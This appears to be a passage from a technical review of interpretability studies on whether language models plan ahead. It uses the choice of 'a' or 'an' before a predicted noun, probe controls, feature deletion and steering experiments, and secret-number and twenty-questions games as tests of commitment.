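A probe can infer "accountant" from the topic in the same way. *ParaScopes* (2025) defines planning at a given scale as the presence of decodable information about content at that scale before the model writes it. This definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so the counting model meets it.

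In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claims based on probes. They trained small neural networks to predict properties of a model's whole answer from its hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it began writing. The six properties were the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether it would answer correctly, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts.

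The evidence is broader than in most such studies. The probes beat chance on all six properties in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They also beat chance on datasets they weren't trained on, such as opening sentences from a different collection of stories, so they hadn't just learned the quirks of one dataset. Within each model family, probe accuracy rose with model size. The probes also predicted an answer's length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their answer as soon as they have processed the prompt, but leave open whether the representations influence what the models write.

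In the animal task, the model received the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence introducing a new animal. Dong and colleagues kept each model's four most frequent animals, in equal numbers, and left out answers with an animal in the first two words. Chance was therefore 25%. But a first sentence about a pond makes a frog more likely, so a probe that detects the pond will beat chance. Testing on a second collection of stories doesn't rule this out, because ponds make frogs more likely there too.

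Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task with Qwen-3 models and with Llama-3 8B, one of the models originally tested. For Llama, the probe's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer except the first. The score came close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models and stayed below 0.5 for the rest.

They then paired prompts that had led to different animals. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced the hidden states at its last token, in every layer, with those from the second prompt. If these states determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%.

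This is good evidence that the states from which the probe read the animal mostly don't determine it, but it doesn't rule out anticipation elsewhere. The first sentence of the original story was still in the text, so later positions could attend to it and arrive at the original animal again. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the swap worked better in Llama-3 8B than in the Qwen-3 models, so the criticism is weakest for the one model that both studies used.

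They also argue from the text itself. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could have written the words before "fox" without having chosen an animal. The article "an" is different because the next word must begin with a vowel sound.

### Controls to look for

The most useful control is a good predictor that uses only the text, but crude shortcuts are also worth checking. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model will write correct code. A probe could therefore succeed just by picking up length, so the study compares its probe with a predictor that uses only length. For articles, the corresponding shortcut is the topic, and the paired prompts about designing and constructing buildings test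 for it.

Another control measures how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a second probe to predict the labels. The hidden states can't contain these made-up labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. They define "selectivity" as the real probe's accuracy minus the second probe's. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is a reason to trust the linear maps for articles somewhat more than the networks in the animal task.

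Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that arbitrary labels create an unnatural task that is best solved by pure memorisation. A newer variant partly addresses this objection by shuffling real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles them among hidden states at the same position, so the control probe can still use the position but nothing more specific. For articles, an experimenter could shuffle nouns among prompts on the same topic. A probe that had detected only that the topic was finance would then do as well on the shuffled nouns as on the real ones.

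Testing on nouns missing from the training data also helps. Kim and Lee kept the same passage from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the same word could still follow an article in both. If an experimenter removed every example with "accountant" from training and the map still produced "accountant" at "is", the map couldn't have learned to link finance with that noun. It would have to rely on a format that the model uses for upcoming words in general. This test works only with maps that use the model's own output table, because a probe with a separate output for each noun never learns the missing ones.

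Results should include the examples that a filter would drop, grouped by the model's confidence, and should give the probability of each decoded noun, not just the top guess. An experimenter could then add up the decoded probabilities of words that begin with a vowel sound and compare the total with the model's probability of "an", including on prompts where the model gets the article wrong. If the total is high where the model wrongly ranks "a" above "an", the model probably represents the word without fully using it. A close match across many prompts would favour lookahead, but the prompt could still cause the decoded noun and the article separately.

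## Changing the represented word to see whether the article changes

Changing the representation of "accountant" at the token "is" should also change the article if the article depends on the noun, but not if the prompt leads to "an" and "accountant" by separate routes. Researchers make such changes in three main ways, which differ in how narrowly they target the noun.

Patching is the coarsest way to change the represented word. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts, saves a hidden state or the output of one component from one run, and puts it in the same place in the other run. If the article changes, something in the copied values influences it. Patching copies everything in the state or output, so it can show where the relevant information is but not what it is.

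Deleting or boosting a feature is more selective. The experimenter splits the model's activity into features, then sets one to zero or multiplies it while the model runs. If deleting the "accountant" feature makes "an" less likely, the model was relying on that feature at its normal strength. If the probability of "an" doesn't change, another feature may have had the same effect. Boosting can reveal a connection between the noun and the article that is normally too weak to change the output.

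Steering adds a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the hidden state. Experimenters usually compute the direction by averaging the hidden states from prompts that call for one noun and subtracting the average for prompts that call for another. This method needs no dictionary of features and works on any model whose hidden states they can edit. But the direction contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, which may include the article.

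### The "an" neuron in GPT-2

Two researchers applied patching to "a" and "an" in 2023. They struggled to find a prompt after which GPT-2 would rank "an" first, so they switched from the smallest version to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The prompt that worked began with a sentence about climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model then gave "an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, it preferred continuations such as "picked up".

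For the second run they replaced "apple" with "lemon", so that the model preferred "a". They then restored one piece of the apple run at a time. If $D$ is the score for "an" minus the score for "a", the share of the difference that a piece recovers is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}$$

Restoring the output of the feedforward network in layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference. Restoring just one of that network's thousands of neurons recovered 50%, so the others added nothing. The neuron's output weights closely match the vocabulary entry for "an", so its activation directly raises that token's score.

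The neuron also matters outside this one prompt. In a varied collection of about 10 million tokens, the more active the neuron was, the more often GPT-2 Large ranked "an" first. But the model ranked "an" first only about 1,500 times, while the word occurred about 12,000 times, so it correctly predicted at most one in eight occurrences.

A neuron that promotes "an" doesn't show that the model represented the noun. However a model arrives at "an", something near the end of the computation has to raise its score, so every explanation predicts such a neuron. We still need to know what activates it. The researchers looked briefly at its inputs and found no single layer that was mainly responsible. The prompt already contains the word "apple", so attention could carry a signal from "apple tree" to the neuron without the model ever representing an apple as the next thing to write. Replacing "apple"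 with "lemon" changes the topic, any represented noun and the article at once, so it can't show whether the topic or a represented noun determined the article.

Follow-up work shows how context alone could activate such a neuron. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for neurons that promote one token and for the attention heads that activate them. One head activates an "as" neuron after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". Different heads activate a "number" neuron for rankings ("peaked at number one") and for identification numbers ("passport number"). None of these examples requires the model to represent the word that comes after "as" or "number".

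Such clear cases seem to be a minority. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head is active and then use the description to classify new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was about 0.575, where guessing gives about 0.5. Switching off a head lowered the probability of its token only slightly, though more on prompts where the head was active. Still, the "an" neuron could work the same way, through a direct association in which a head responds to descriptions of people who handle money.

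### From "accountant" to "an" in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen traced the inputs that the GPT-2 study had left open. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that each imitate one feedforward network by way of a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once. If $h$ is the input to the feedforward network and $m$ is its output, a transcoder computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad m \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

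where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function and each entry of $z$ is a feature. The transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. An experimenter can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. To change a feature, Hanna and Ameisen replace $z$ with an edited version $z'$ and add $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the output of the real network. The rest of the model runs as usual.

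They then drew a circuit for each prompt, a graph whose links measure how much one active feature directly raises another. To make these effects add up exactly, they held the attention weights constant, so the graph leaves out how features affect where the model attends.

When the 14-billion-parameter model processes the accountant prompt, features for accounting are active at "is". They activate features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that raise the score of the article "an". The accounting features also respond to accounting in ordinary text, so they don't seem to exist specially for planning. Hanna and Ameisen call all features for the later word "planning features", but "word features" is a more neutral name.

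When models correctly predicted "an", more of the prompt's influence on the output passed through word features than when they got it wrong, but the share was small in both cases. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that most of the influence passes through features that detect the need for an article and make both "a" and "an" more likely.

The circuit is only a hypothesis about which features matter, so the researchers tested it by changing the word features. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five sharply raised the probability of "an". Boosting the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often fail to write "an" without it. Neither intervention had much effect on items that call for "a".

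Deleting features is better evidence than boosting them about what the model normally does, since a model may never activate a feature at five times its usual strength. But the rule for selecting word features also includes some that respond to accounting in general, so deleting them may remove part of the topic along with the noun. It would help to repeat the deletion with only the features that promote "accountant" itself.

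Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether changing other features would have the same effect. For each item, they randomly chose an equal number of features from those active at "is". Deleting these occasionally hurt performance, and multiplying them didn't help, so general damage to the model can't explain the main result. But the random features match the word features only in number. A stricter control would delete features that respond to money or bookkeeping but don't promote any profession. If that also made "an" much less likely, the topic would be promoting the article independently of the noun.

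With all other features frozen to test the "direct effect" account, deleting the features for the represented word did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. The effect of "accountant" on "an" therefore depends on the features in between.

Hanna and Ameisen boosted the word features outside the original task, while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the intended noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the features don't promote the articles directly. It also means that representing a noun isn't enough to produce its article. In the accountant prompt, the worked example indicates that an article comes next, while at an arbitrary point in a story the model may write the boosted noun immediately. A fairer test of agreement would count how often the article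 was right in the stories where the noun did follow "a" or "an".

The Spanish task supports the same conclusion. Changing the word features that Hanna and Ameisen found had little effect on "el" and "la". The main reason may be that the models had few such features on these items. But the features also respond to the noun in English, and "octopus" has no grammatical gender. A representation of the noun can help with the article only if the model has linked it to the property that the article depends on.

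Deleting the represented noun weakens support for "an", so replacing it with a noun that takes "a" should change the article. Hanna and Ameisen tried this kind of replacement in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the coming noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, for nouns such as horses, bedrooms and paintings. For each pairing, they suppressed the features of one noun and boosted those of the other. The measure word switched to match the new noun in 20% to 52.2% of cases, depending on the model, and larger models generally switched more often.

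The effect was about half as large with the other features frozen, so much more of it was direct than in the English task. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. For example, the measure word for cattle is used for livestock generally, so a "cow" feature might promote it by similarity alone. "A" and "an" have no such link to a noun's meaning, so swapping "accountant" for "bookkeeper" would be a cleaner version of the same experiment.

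### Whether "an accountant" is a single unit

The stored-phrase explanation also predicts the deletion result. The features labelled "accountant" may represent the whole phrase "an accountant", in which case deleting them would also remove "an".

Hanna and Ameisen base their reply on the subtraction task, where a stored phrase is a less plausible explanation and the interventions gave similar results. Deleting features for the upcoming number made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. Features for 1 were common, but features for numbers above 3 were rare, either because the models lack them or because the transcoders fail to capture them.

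The story experiment addresses the objection more directly. If the boosted features represented the phrase "an accountant", boosting them should have produced the whole phrase, but it mostly produced the noun alone. Some stored phrases may still contribute for common professions. If so, deleting the features should affect the article less for nouns that rarely follow it directly.

### Steering the answer to a question

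Maar and colleagues asked whether steering a model towards a different answer also changes the article before it. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used ten pairs of nouns, each in both directions, for a total of 20. In each pair, one noun takes "an" and the other takes "a", such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale".

For each noun they had 13 questions for computing the steering vector and five for testing it. None of the questions contains the answer. Every prompt began with two worked examples, answered "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so the models saw both articles before answering. To steer from "eye" to "heart", they added

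$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{heart}} - \bar h_{\text{eye}}\big)$$

to the hidden state at one token near the end of the question, where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over a noun's 13 questions. They tried the last word, the question mark and the token after it, in the middle 80% of layers, and reported the best combination for each model. The best place was usually the last word, although for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions it was the question mark. The model then had several more tokens of the prompt to process before it chose the article.

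Steering made the target noun more frequent in the answers, though on pointed questions it was still much less frequent than when the question asks for it. The articles moved in the predicted direction in all 23 models. When Maar and colleagues steered a question about an "an" noun towards an "a" noun, fewer answers contained "an" and more contained "a". Steering the other way reversed this. The same happened with neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for the elephant and the whale.

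Reporting the best layer and position probably makes the effect look larger than it would if they had been chosen in advance, but this is unlikely to explain why the articles shifted in the expected direction in every model. The measure is also imprecise because it counts "a" or "an" anywhere in the answer, even when the article doesn't belong to the target noun.

It is harder to tell what the difference vector changed. By the last word of a question, the hidden state contains a lot of information about the question. Questions about the heart may mention blood or beating, and questions about the eye may mention sight. Adding the vector could make the model continue as if asked about the heart. A model that directly associates such questions with "a" would then also change its article, and would change its noun separately. The test is therefore closer to patching a whole state than to editing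 one represented word, and it can't by itself distinguish lookahead from retrieval.

In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues found that such a vector can change the verb without changing the number to the intended one. They gave Gemma 3 27B subtraction questions whose answer was 1 or 3 and had it continue from "Now there". When they steered from 1 towards 3, the model wrote "are" in 52.8% of cases but never wrote "3". When they steered from 3 towards 1, it wrote "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%.

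Steering was much more effective on one prompt, in which 4 of 7 keys were lost. It produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When Maar and colleagues instead wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1". So the steered model didn't write "1" merely to agree with "is", and the vector must also have carried something about the number. This is fairly good evidence that the model represented the answer in that case. But with about ten test questions per answer, a 93% rate on one prompt is enough to account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

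### Steering by the sound of the forecast word

Kim and Lee tried to change only the sound of the represented word. They had two tools from their other experiments: the direction $d$ that separates vowel-initial from consonant-initial tokens, and the map $W_\ell$ that forecasts the word after the article from the hidden state before it. By running $W_\ell$ backwards, they found the direction at "is" that corresponds to the sound of the forecast word:

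$$s_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^\top d}{\lVert W_\ell^\top d\rVert}$$

They then replaced only the component of the hidden state along $s_\ell$. In 1,000 cases where the model favoured "a", they set this component to its average value before "an". In 1,000 cases where it favoured "an", they set it to its average value before "a". In the three models with one to three billion parameters, this flipped the top-ranked article in about 84–90% of cases at the best layers. In Llama 3.3 70B the rate was 86.1%. In that model, "an" flipped to "a" more often (92.5%) than "a" flipped to "an" (79.7%), as one would expect if "a" is the default.

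A stored phrase such as "an accountant" wouldn't explain the effect of this intervention, since no matching phrase with "a" exists. But the intervention may be less precise than it looks, because the direction $s_\ell$ may represent the article instead of the sound of the noun. Kim and Lee trained the map on cases where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly. In those cases, if the model predicts "an" at "is", the word after the article almost certainly begins with a vowel sound. The map could therefore learn to infer that sound from the model's prediction of "an". Running the map backwards would then produce a direction for the article itself, and the intervention would change the article directly, without changing any representation of the noun.

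The last layer makes the problem concrete, because only the output step comes after it. Leaving aside the final rescaling, moving the hidden state by an amount $\delta$ along $s$ changes the difference between the two scores by

$$\Delta(u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}}) = \delta\, s^\top (w_{\text{an}} - w_{\text{a}})$$

where $w_{\text{an}}$ and $w_{\text{a}}$ are the rows of the output table for the two articles. If the article flips, $s$ must itself point towards one article and away from the other. No later layer is left to look up the sound of a noun and choose the article from it.

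Kim and Lee report flips at this same layer in 74.9% of French cases and 66.3% of Italian cases. In the 70-billion-parameter model, steering worked only in the final layers, with the best result at layer 78 of 80. The forecast can be read from earlier layers, but lookahead explains this order no better than a steering direction that simply overlaps with the article decision, which the model also completes late.

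None of this counts against lookahead, because a model that derives the article from the noun's sound would also end up with the two closely aligned. Kim and Lee note that they inferred the mechanism through an auxiliary map and didn't identify the computations behind it. They could sharpen the test by removing the component of $s_\ell$ along $w_{\text{an}} - w_{\text{a}}$ and steering in earlier layers. If the article still changed, later layers would have to be converting the sound into an article.

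### When a vector contains the article

Both steering studies thus have a version of the same weakness, and research on steering in general suggests the worry is realistic. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared 24 pairs of answer classes in five models, using vectors made by subtracting averages. The vectors worked best for concepts where the right token could already be decoded from an intermediate layer with the logit lens. The correlations between steering success and this decodability were 0.86 to 0.91.

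Billa attributes this to the tokens that the added direction itself promotes when it passes through the output step. In three models, the weight that a direction gave to the target token correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with the change in that token's probability. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the middle layer had no effect on factual tasks, even though a small neural probe could recover most of the answers there. Vectors of this kind tend to work when they push a particular token. If an experimenter computes a vector at "is" from prompts that call for "an accountant" and "a builder", the vector may well push "an".

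The concern that a vector promotes "an" directly applies less to the vectors of Maar and colleagues, who added them several tokens before the article and mostly in middle layers. If a vector only promoted "an" at the last word of the question, its effect would have to reach the article through attention. The main alternative explanation for their results is that the vector changes how the model represents the question.

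Different prompts could reduce both problems. An experimenter could compute the vector from prompts that ask for a bare noun, such as a form with the field "Job title:", where the model has no article to prepare. Adding that vector to a prompt that needs an article would test whether the model writes the article that matches the noun. To hold the topic constant, the pair could be near-synonyms such as "lawyer" and "attorney". If the description in the prompt fits both words, direct association would not favor either article, so a shift from "a" to "an" would have to come from the represented word.

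Until someone changes the represented word and checks whether the article changes, the best evidence that the noun affects the article comes from deleting word features. Hanna and Ameisen choose those features by their relation to the noun, so the selection doesn't favour features that promote "an". The freezing test shows that the deleted features influence the article through other features.

### Why the studies disagree about model size

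Hanna and Ameisen find that only models with at least 14 billion parameters choose "an" reliably. But Maar and colleagues report planning in models with 1 billion parameters or more, and Kim and Lee report flips in about nine out of ten cases in models with one to three billion. Differences in which cases each study included and what it counted explain most of the conflict.

| | Prompts | Cases included | What counts as success |
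|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A description, after one worked example that usually contains "a" | All 458 items, whether or not the model gets them right | The right article ranks first |
| Maar and colleagues | A question, after one example with "a" and one with "an" | Questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly | The share of each article shifts under steering |
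| Kim and Lee | Two consecutive sentences from Wikipedia | Places where the model already ranks the article and the next word first | The top-ranked article flips under steering |

The selection of cases probably matters most. Suppose a small model ranks "an" first in only 10 of 100 places where the text has it. Its recall is 10%, which Hanna and Ameisen would count as a clear failure. Kim and Lee would keep at most those 10 places, and if steering flipped the article in nine of them, they would report a rate of 90%, and both figures would be correct. GPT-2 Large, which predicted at most one "an" in eight, could score just as well if it were tested only where it had predicted "an" correctly.

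Wikipedia text also contains many easy cases. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a character appears "as a member of the Justice League", a familiar wording that makes both the article and the noun easy to predict. Descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" require the model to find a word before choosing the article. Maar and colleagues made this step easier by keeping only questions that small models could answer. Their second worked example ends in "an airplane", which may offset some of the usual preference for "a".

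The tests also use different measures. In the question-answering test, a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of answers with "an" counts as an effect of steering. But a model that gave "an" a probability of 15% would still fail an item that requires "an" to rank first. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models fail many items too, yet they have word features that can push them towards "an".

Hanna and Ameisen looked at why the middle-sized models fail. On items that call for "an", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had many active word features when they chose correctly and notably fewer when they didn't. At least part of their difficulty seems to be that they don't represent the noun strongly enough in time. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active word features even on the items it got wrong, so its remaining errors probably arise later, in the step from noun to article.

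The findings for the smallest models may still conflict. Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had very few active word features, while Maar and colleagues and Kim and Lee found effects in models of about that size. The model families differ, and transcoders may miss features that a steering vector captures. The steering results could also reflect article or topic information instead of a represented noun. Applying both methods to the same small model and prompts, and recording the odds of "an" against "a" instead of the top-ranked token, would resolve much of the conflict.

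### Whether "a" needs lookahead at all

In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, word features mattered for "an" but hardly at all for "a". The most obvious explanation is that a model writes "a" by default and needs to represent the noun only to write "an" instead. Such a model could work with connections from vowel-initial nouns to "an" and none from consonant-initial nouns to "a". Representing "bookkeeper" would then have no effect on the article before it.

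Part of the asymmetry may come from the measure, however, because Hanna and Ameisen report changes in the probability of the correct article, and a probability near 1 can rise only slightly. Suppose that, with no noun represented, the worked example and the base rate together give "an" a probability of 0.05 and "a" a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that any represented noun shifts the difference in scores by 4 points towards its own article.

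| Represented noun | Right article | Probability before deletion | Probability after deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | an | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| bookkeeper | a | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In this invented model, both nouns influence the article equally, but deleting "bookkeeper" appears to do almost nothing. Reporting how much the difference between the scores changes would avoid this problem.

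Other evidence suggests that the asymmetry is at least partly real. The share of influence that passes through word features isn't limited by the same ceiling, and for "an" it was higher when the model chose correctly. For "a" the pattern was weakly reversed, although the models had about as many word features active on both kinds of item. The noun seems not to have helped the models choose "a".

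An experimenter could test this directly by putting several examples such as "is an architect" and "is an engineer" before a description of a bookkeeper, to make "an" the default. If the model still wrote "a", the experimenter could delete the features for "bookkeeper". A switch to "an" would show that nouns beginning with a consonant also influence the article when the context favours the wrong form.

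## Testing whether the later word is already fixed

Deleting the features for "accountant" makes Qwen-3 less likely to write "an", which is evidence that the noun influences the article, but not that the model has already chosen the noun. A model that gives some weight to both "accountant" and "auditor" would write "an" partly because of each, and the sampling program could still draw either one. The model has committed to a word only if it writes the same word in repeated runs and after small disturbances.

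### Same text, different nouns

The simplest test is to sample many continuations of the same text. The model's hidden states at the end of that text are the same in every run, apart from numerical noise. If some runs continue with "accountant" and others with "auditor", the difference came from random sampling, and the text had not fixed the noun.

The result can change from one position to the next. If runs from "is" split between several nouns but runs from "is an" all give "accountant", the noun was open at "is" and sampling "an" settled it. If the runs from "is an" vary too, the noun was still open after the article. With the invented probabilities, one run in seven would continue "an" with "auditor".

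Someone who can read the model's probabilities needs few runs, but someone who sees only the text may miss a rare noun. If all of $n$ runs give the same noun, the other nouns could still have a combined probability, at 95% confidence, of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 14% after 20 runs and 1% after 300.

### When one noun has nearly all the probability

Suppose the description leaves only one plausible noun, and the model writes it in 999 runs out of 1,000. The model may have settled on the noun by the time it wrote "is", or it may have worked it out only after writing the article. In the subtraction task, for example, the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote the right number after the right verb, but they chose "are" when the answer was 1. The text made the number practically certain, yet this had no visible effect on the verb. Near-certainty therefore shows that the text and the model's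 parameters determine the word, but not that the model has represented it at a given position. Testing for that representation requires decoding and intervention.

Repetition shows even less if the program always takes the most probable token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if each token is the most probable one given the text before it, restarting the model anywhere along its own output produces the same remaining tokens. If a researcher cuts a finished answer off at every token in turn and lets the model complete it, the final answer will be the same from every cut, including a cut before the first token. Any deterministic procedure would give this result, so it does not show that the model had its answer from the start.

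A model can give the same answer every time even when that answer is only slightly more probable than another. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3 models for a number between 1 and 30. Among these numbers, Qwen3-8B gave 15 a probability of 0.53 and 17 a probability of 0.47. Always choosing the most probable token would produce 15 every time.

A low temperature above 0 has a similar effect. In the secret-number game of Huang and colleagues, one version of GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs at temperature 1 and in 89.5% at temperature 0.1. At 0.1, its yes rates for the different numbers added up to 0.985, very close to the total of 1 expected from a model holding one number. Repeated-sampling tests should therefore use temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

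If a later word is already fixed, it should also survive small disturbances. Huang and Liu changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15 by raising the activation of a single neuron just before the answer. Both numbers begin with the token "1", and the edit ended before the model processed that digit. When the model chose the second digit, the visible text was therefore the same in both runs, and only the stored keys and values from the earlier position differed. By copying some of these between runs, Huang and Liu traced part of the effect through them to the second digit. In the same way, a hidden state at "is" could affect the noun even after the model has written "an".

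Changing one neuron changed the number, so the number was influenced but not yet fixed. Huang and Liu picked this prompt afterwards because the answer switched. On another prompt, changing the same neuron shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17. An answer may switch because of a small influence on a close choice, or stay the same despite some influence, so it is better to measure probabilities than to count switches.

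### Supplying the wrong article

The forced-article test shows what happens in runs that would otherwise be rare. The model can't tell an "a" the experimenter supplied from one the program sampled, because the text is the same.

It is also a controlled version of repeated sampling. The hidden state at "is" is identical whether "a" or "an" follows, so anything represented there remains available in both cases. If the noun was already fixed at "is", changing the article should make almost no difference to it:

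$$P(\text{accountant follows} \mid \text{prompt, a}) \approx P(\text{accountant follows} \mid \text{prompt, an})$$

The noun should count as following the article even if other words come between them. After a forced "a", the model could still write "accountant", either ungrammatically, as in "a accountant", or after an adjective, as in "a certified accountant". GPT-3 used an adjective when Gwern forced "an" and it continued with "Indian tiger". If the model writes "a bookkeeper" instead, the noun was not fixed.

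One inserted adjective is weak evidence that the model had already chosen "accountant", because "a certified accountant" is an ordinary phrase that it might sometimes write anyway. If the model had already chosen the word, "accountant" should appear about as often after "a" as after "an". The same should be true of nouns that seldom have an adjective before them.

Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models larger than 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time after the right article. After the wrong one, the best models wrote it 30% to 40% of the time, and the others did so less often. The successes included both nouns that take "a" and nouns that take "an". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models sometimes plan so strongly for a word that they write it even when it clashes with the article.

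The drop is at least as informative as the successes. If a model gives the intended noun in more than 80% of cases after one article and in at most 40% after the other, the article changed the next word in at least 40% of the items. In some of these, the model might have gone on to give the intended noun after an adjective, as in "a certified accountant". Hanna and Ameisen compared only the next word with the intended noun, so an adjective counted as a miss. Letting the model finish the sentence would show how often the noun itself changed.

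A model may also write "a accountant" without having committed to the noun. If the article has little effect on its predictions, it will write the most likely noun after either form. In Hanna and Ameisen's subtraction task, the smaller models kept the correct number after the wrong verb, but the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did much worse. When wrongly given "is", the large models tended to write "1" to agree with it. If keeping the number proved commitment, the smallest models would be the most committed, even though they failed to use the number to choose the verb.

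A forced-article test therefore needs a control to check whether the model is sensitive to the article. The experimenter could give the model a neutral opening, such as "She is", add "a" or "an", and see whether the next word fits. Writing "a accountant" in the forced-article test is better evidence that a model had already settled on the word if the model passes this check than if it fails.

The 8-billion-parameter model comes closest to the predicted pattern in the subtraction task. It always chose the right verb, so the number seems to have influenced the verb. Hanna and Ameisen report the sharp loss of accuracy only for the two larger models. But subtraction has one correct answer, which the model can recompute after any verb, so it may have kept the number by recomputing it and not because it had settled on it earlier.

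### The game of twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use this game to argue that a chat model doesn't commit itself in advance. When the human player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player then regenerates this last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. This couldn't happen if the model had chosen an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues suggest instead that all the objects consistent with the answers remain possible, and each new answer rules some out.

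They derive this from how the models work and give no counts from actual games. But the reasoning is the same as for the nouns. The text before the reply is identical each time, so if the object changes, the text had not fixed it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game and compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise" version, in which nobody chooses an object beforehand and one emerges from the questions.

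Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could record an object in hidden text, or in coded form in the visible conversation, and then stick to it. They also take no position on whether the model explicitly represents the possible objects. Their argument is about behaviour and would hold whether the hidden states represented several objects or none.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a cleaner version of the test that uses a secret number. The program runs at temperature 0 until the player asks for the number, then at a higher temperature for the final reply. Every game therefore reaches that question in the same state. If the numbers given in the replies differ between games, no game can have had its own number before that point.

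"Deferred commitment" is Shkolnikov's name for the error of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Even if a model always answers 7, it does so after processing the question, so the answer alone can't show that 7 was already selected when the model said it was ready.

### Experiments with secret numbers, words and diagnoses

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) uses a version of the game in which the model loses as soon as one of its answers contradicts the earlier ones. The model could win without choosing a secret word, by checking each new answer against the conversation so far.

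Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model hasn't settled on a secret object, either. Huang and colleagues told models to think of an object and asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects on properties such as size, weight and density. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of games without a contradiction. GPT-4o mini completed none. But GPT-4o still completed only 21% when it was told the object at every step, so many of the contradictions must come from mistakes in comparing objects. Knowing the object does help, though. When GPT-4o was given the correct rankings for each property, also telling it the object raised the completion rate from 3% to 27.5%.

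Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers or ten entities, told it to choose one secretly, and had a second model ask it yes/no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the first model had chosen, so the question didn't affect the main game. The named item changed at least once in almost every game. With GPT-4o, it changed on 43% of turns for numbers and 23% for entities.

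The model holding the secret ran at temperature 0 in most of these tests, so the changes must have come from the added questions and answers, not from random sampling. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the follow-up question reveals only what the model favours after processing that question, and that there may never have been an earlier belief to drift. This is a good objection to the word "drift", but under either interpretation the model was not committed to one item.

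Luo and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their initial values. After training, the number changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but it still changed at least once in 95% of games. So training can make a model more likely to give the same answer from turn to turn without adding a private memory.

Baldelli and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They had four models host Hangman for four turns, then copied the game into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In the others they named five words that still fit the board and asked whether each was the secret word. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games. When they could keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, they passed in 82% to 98%.

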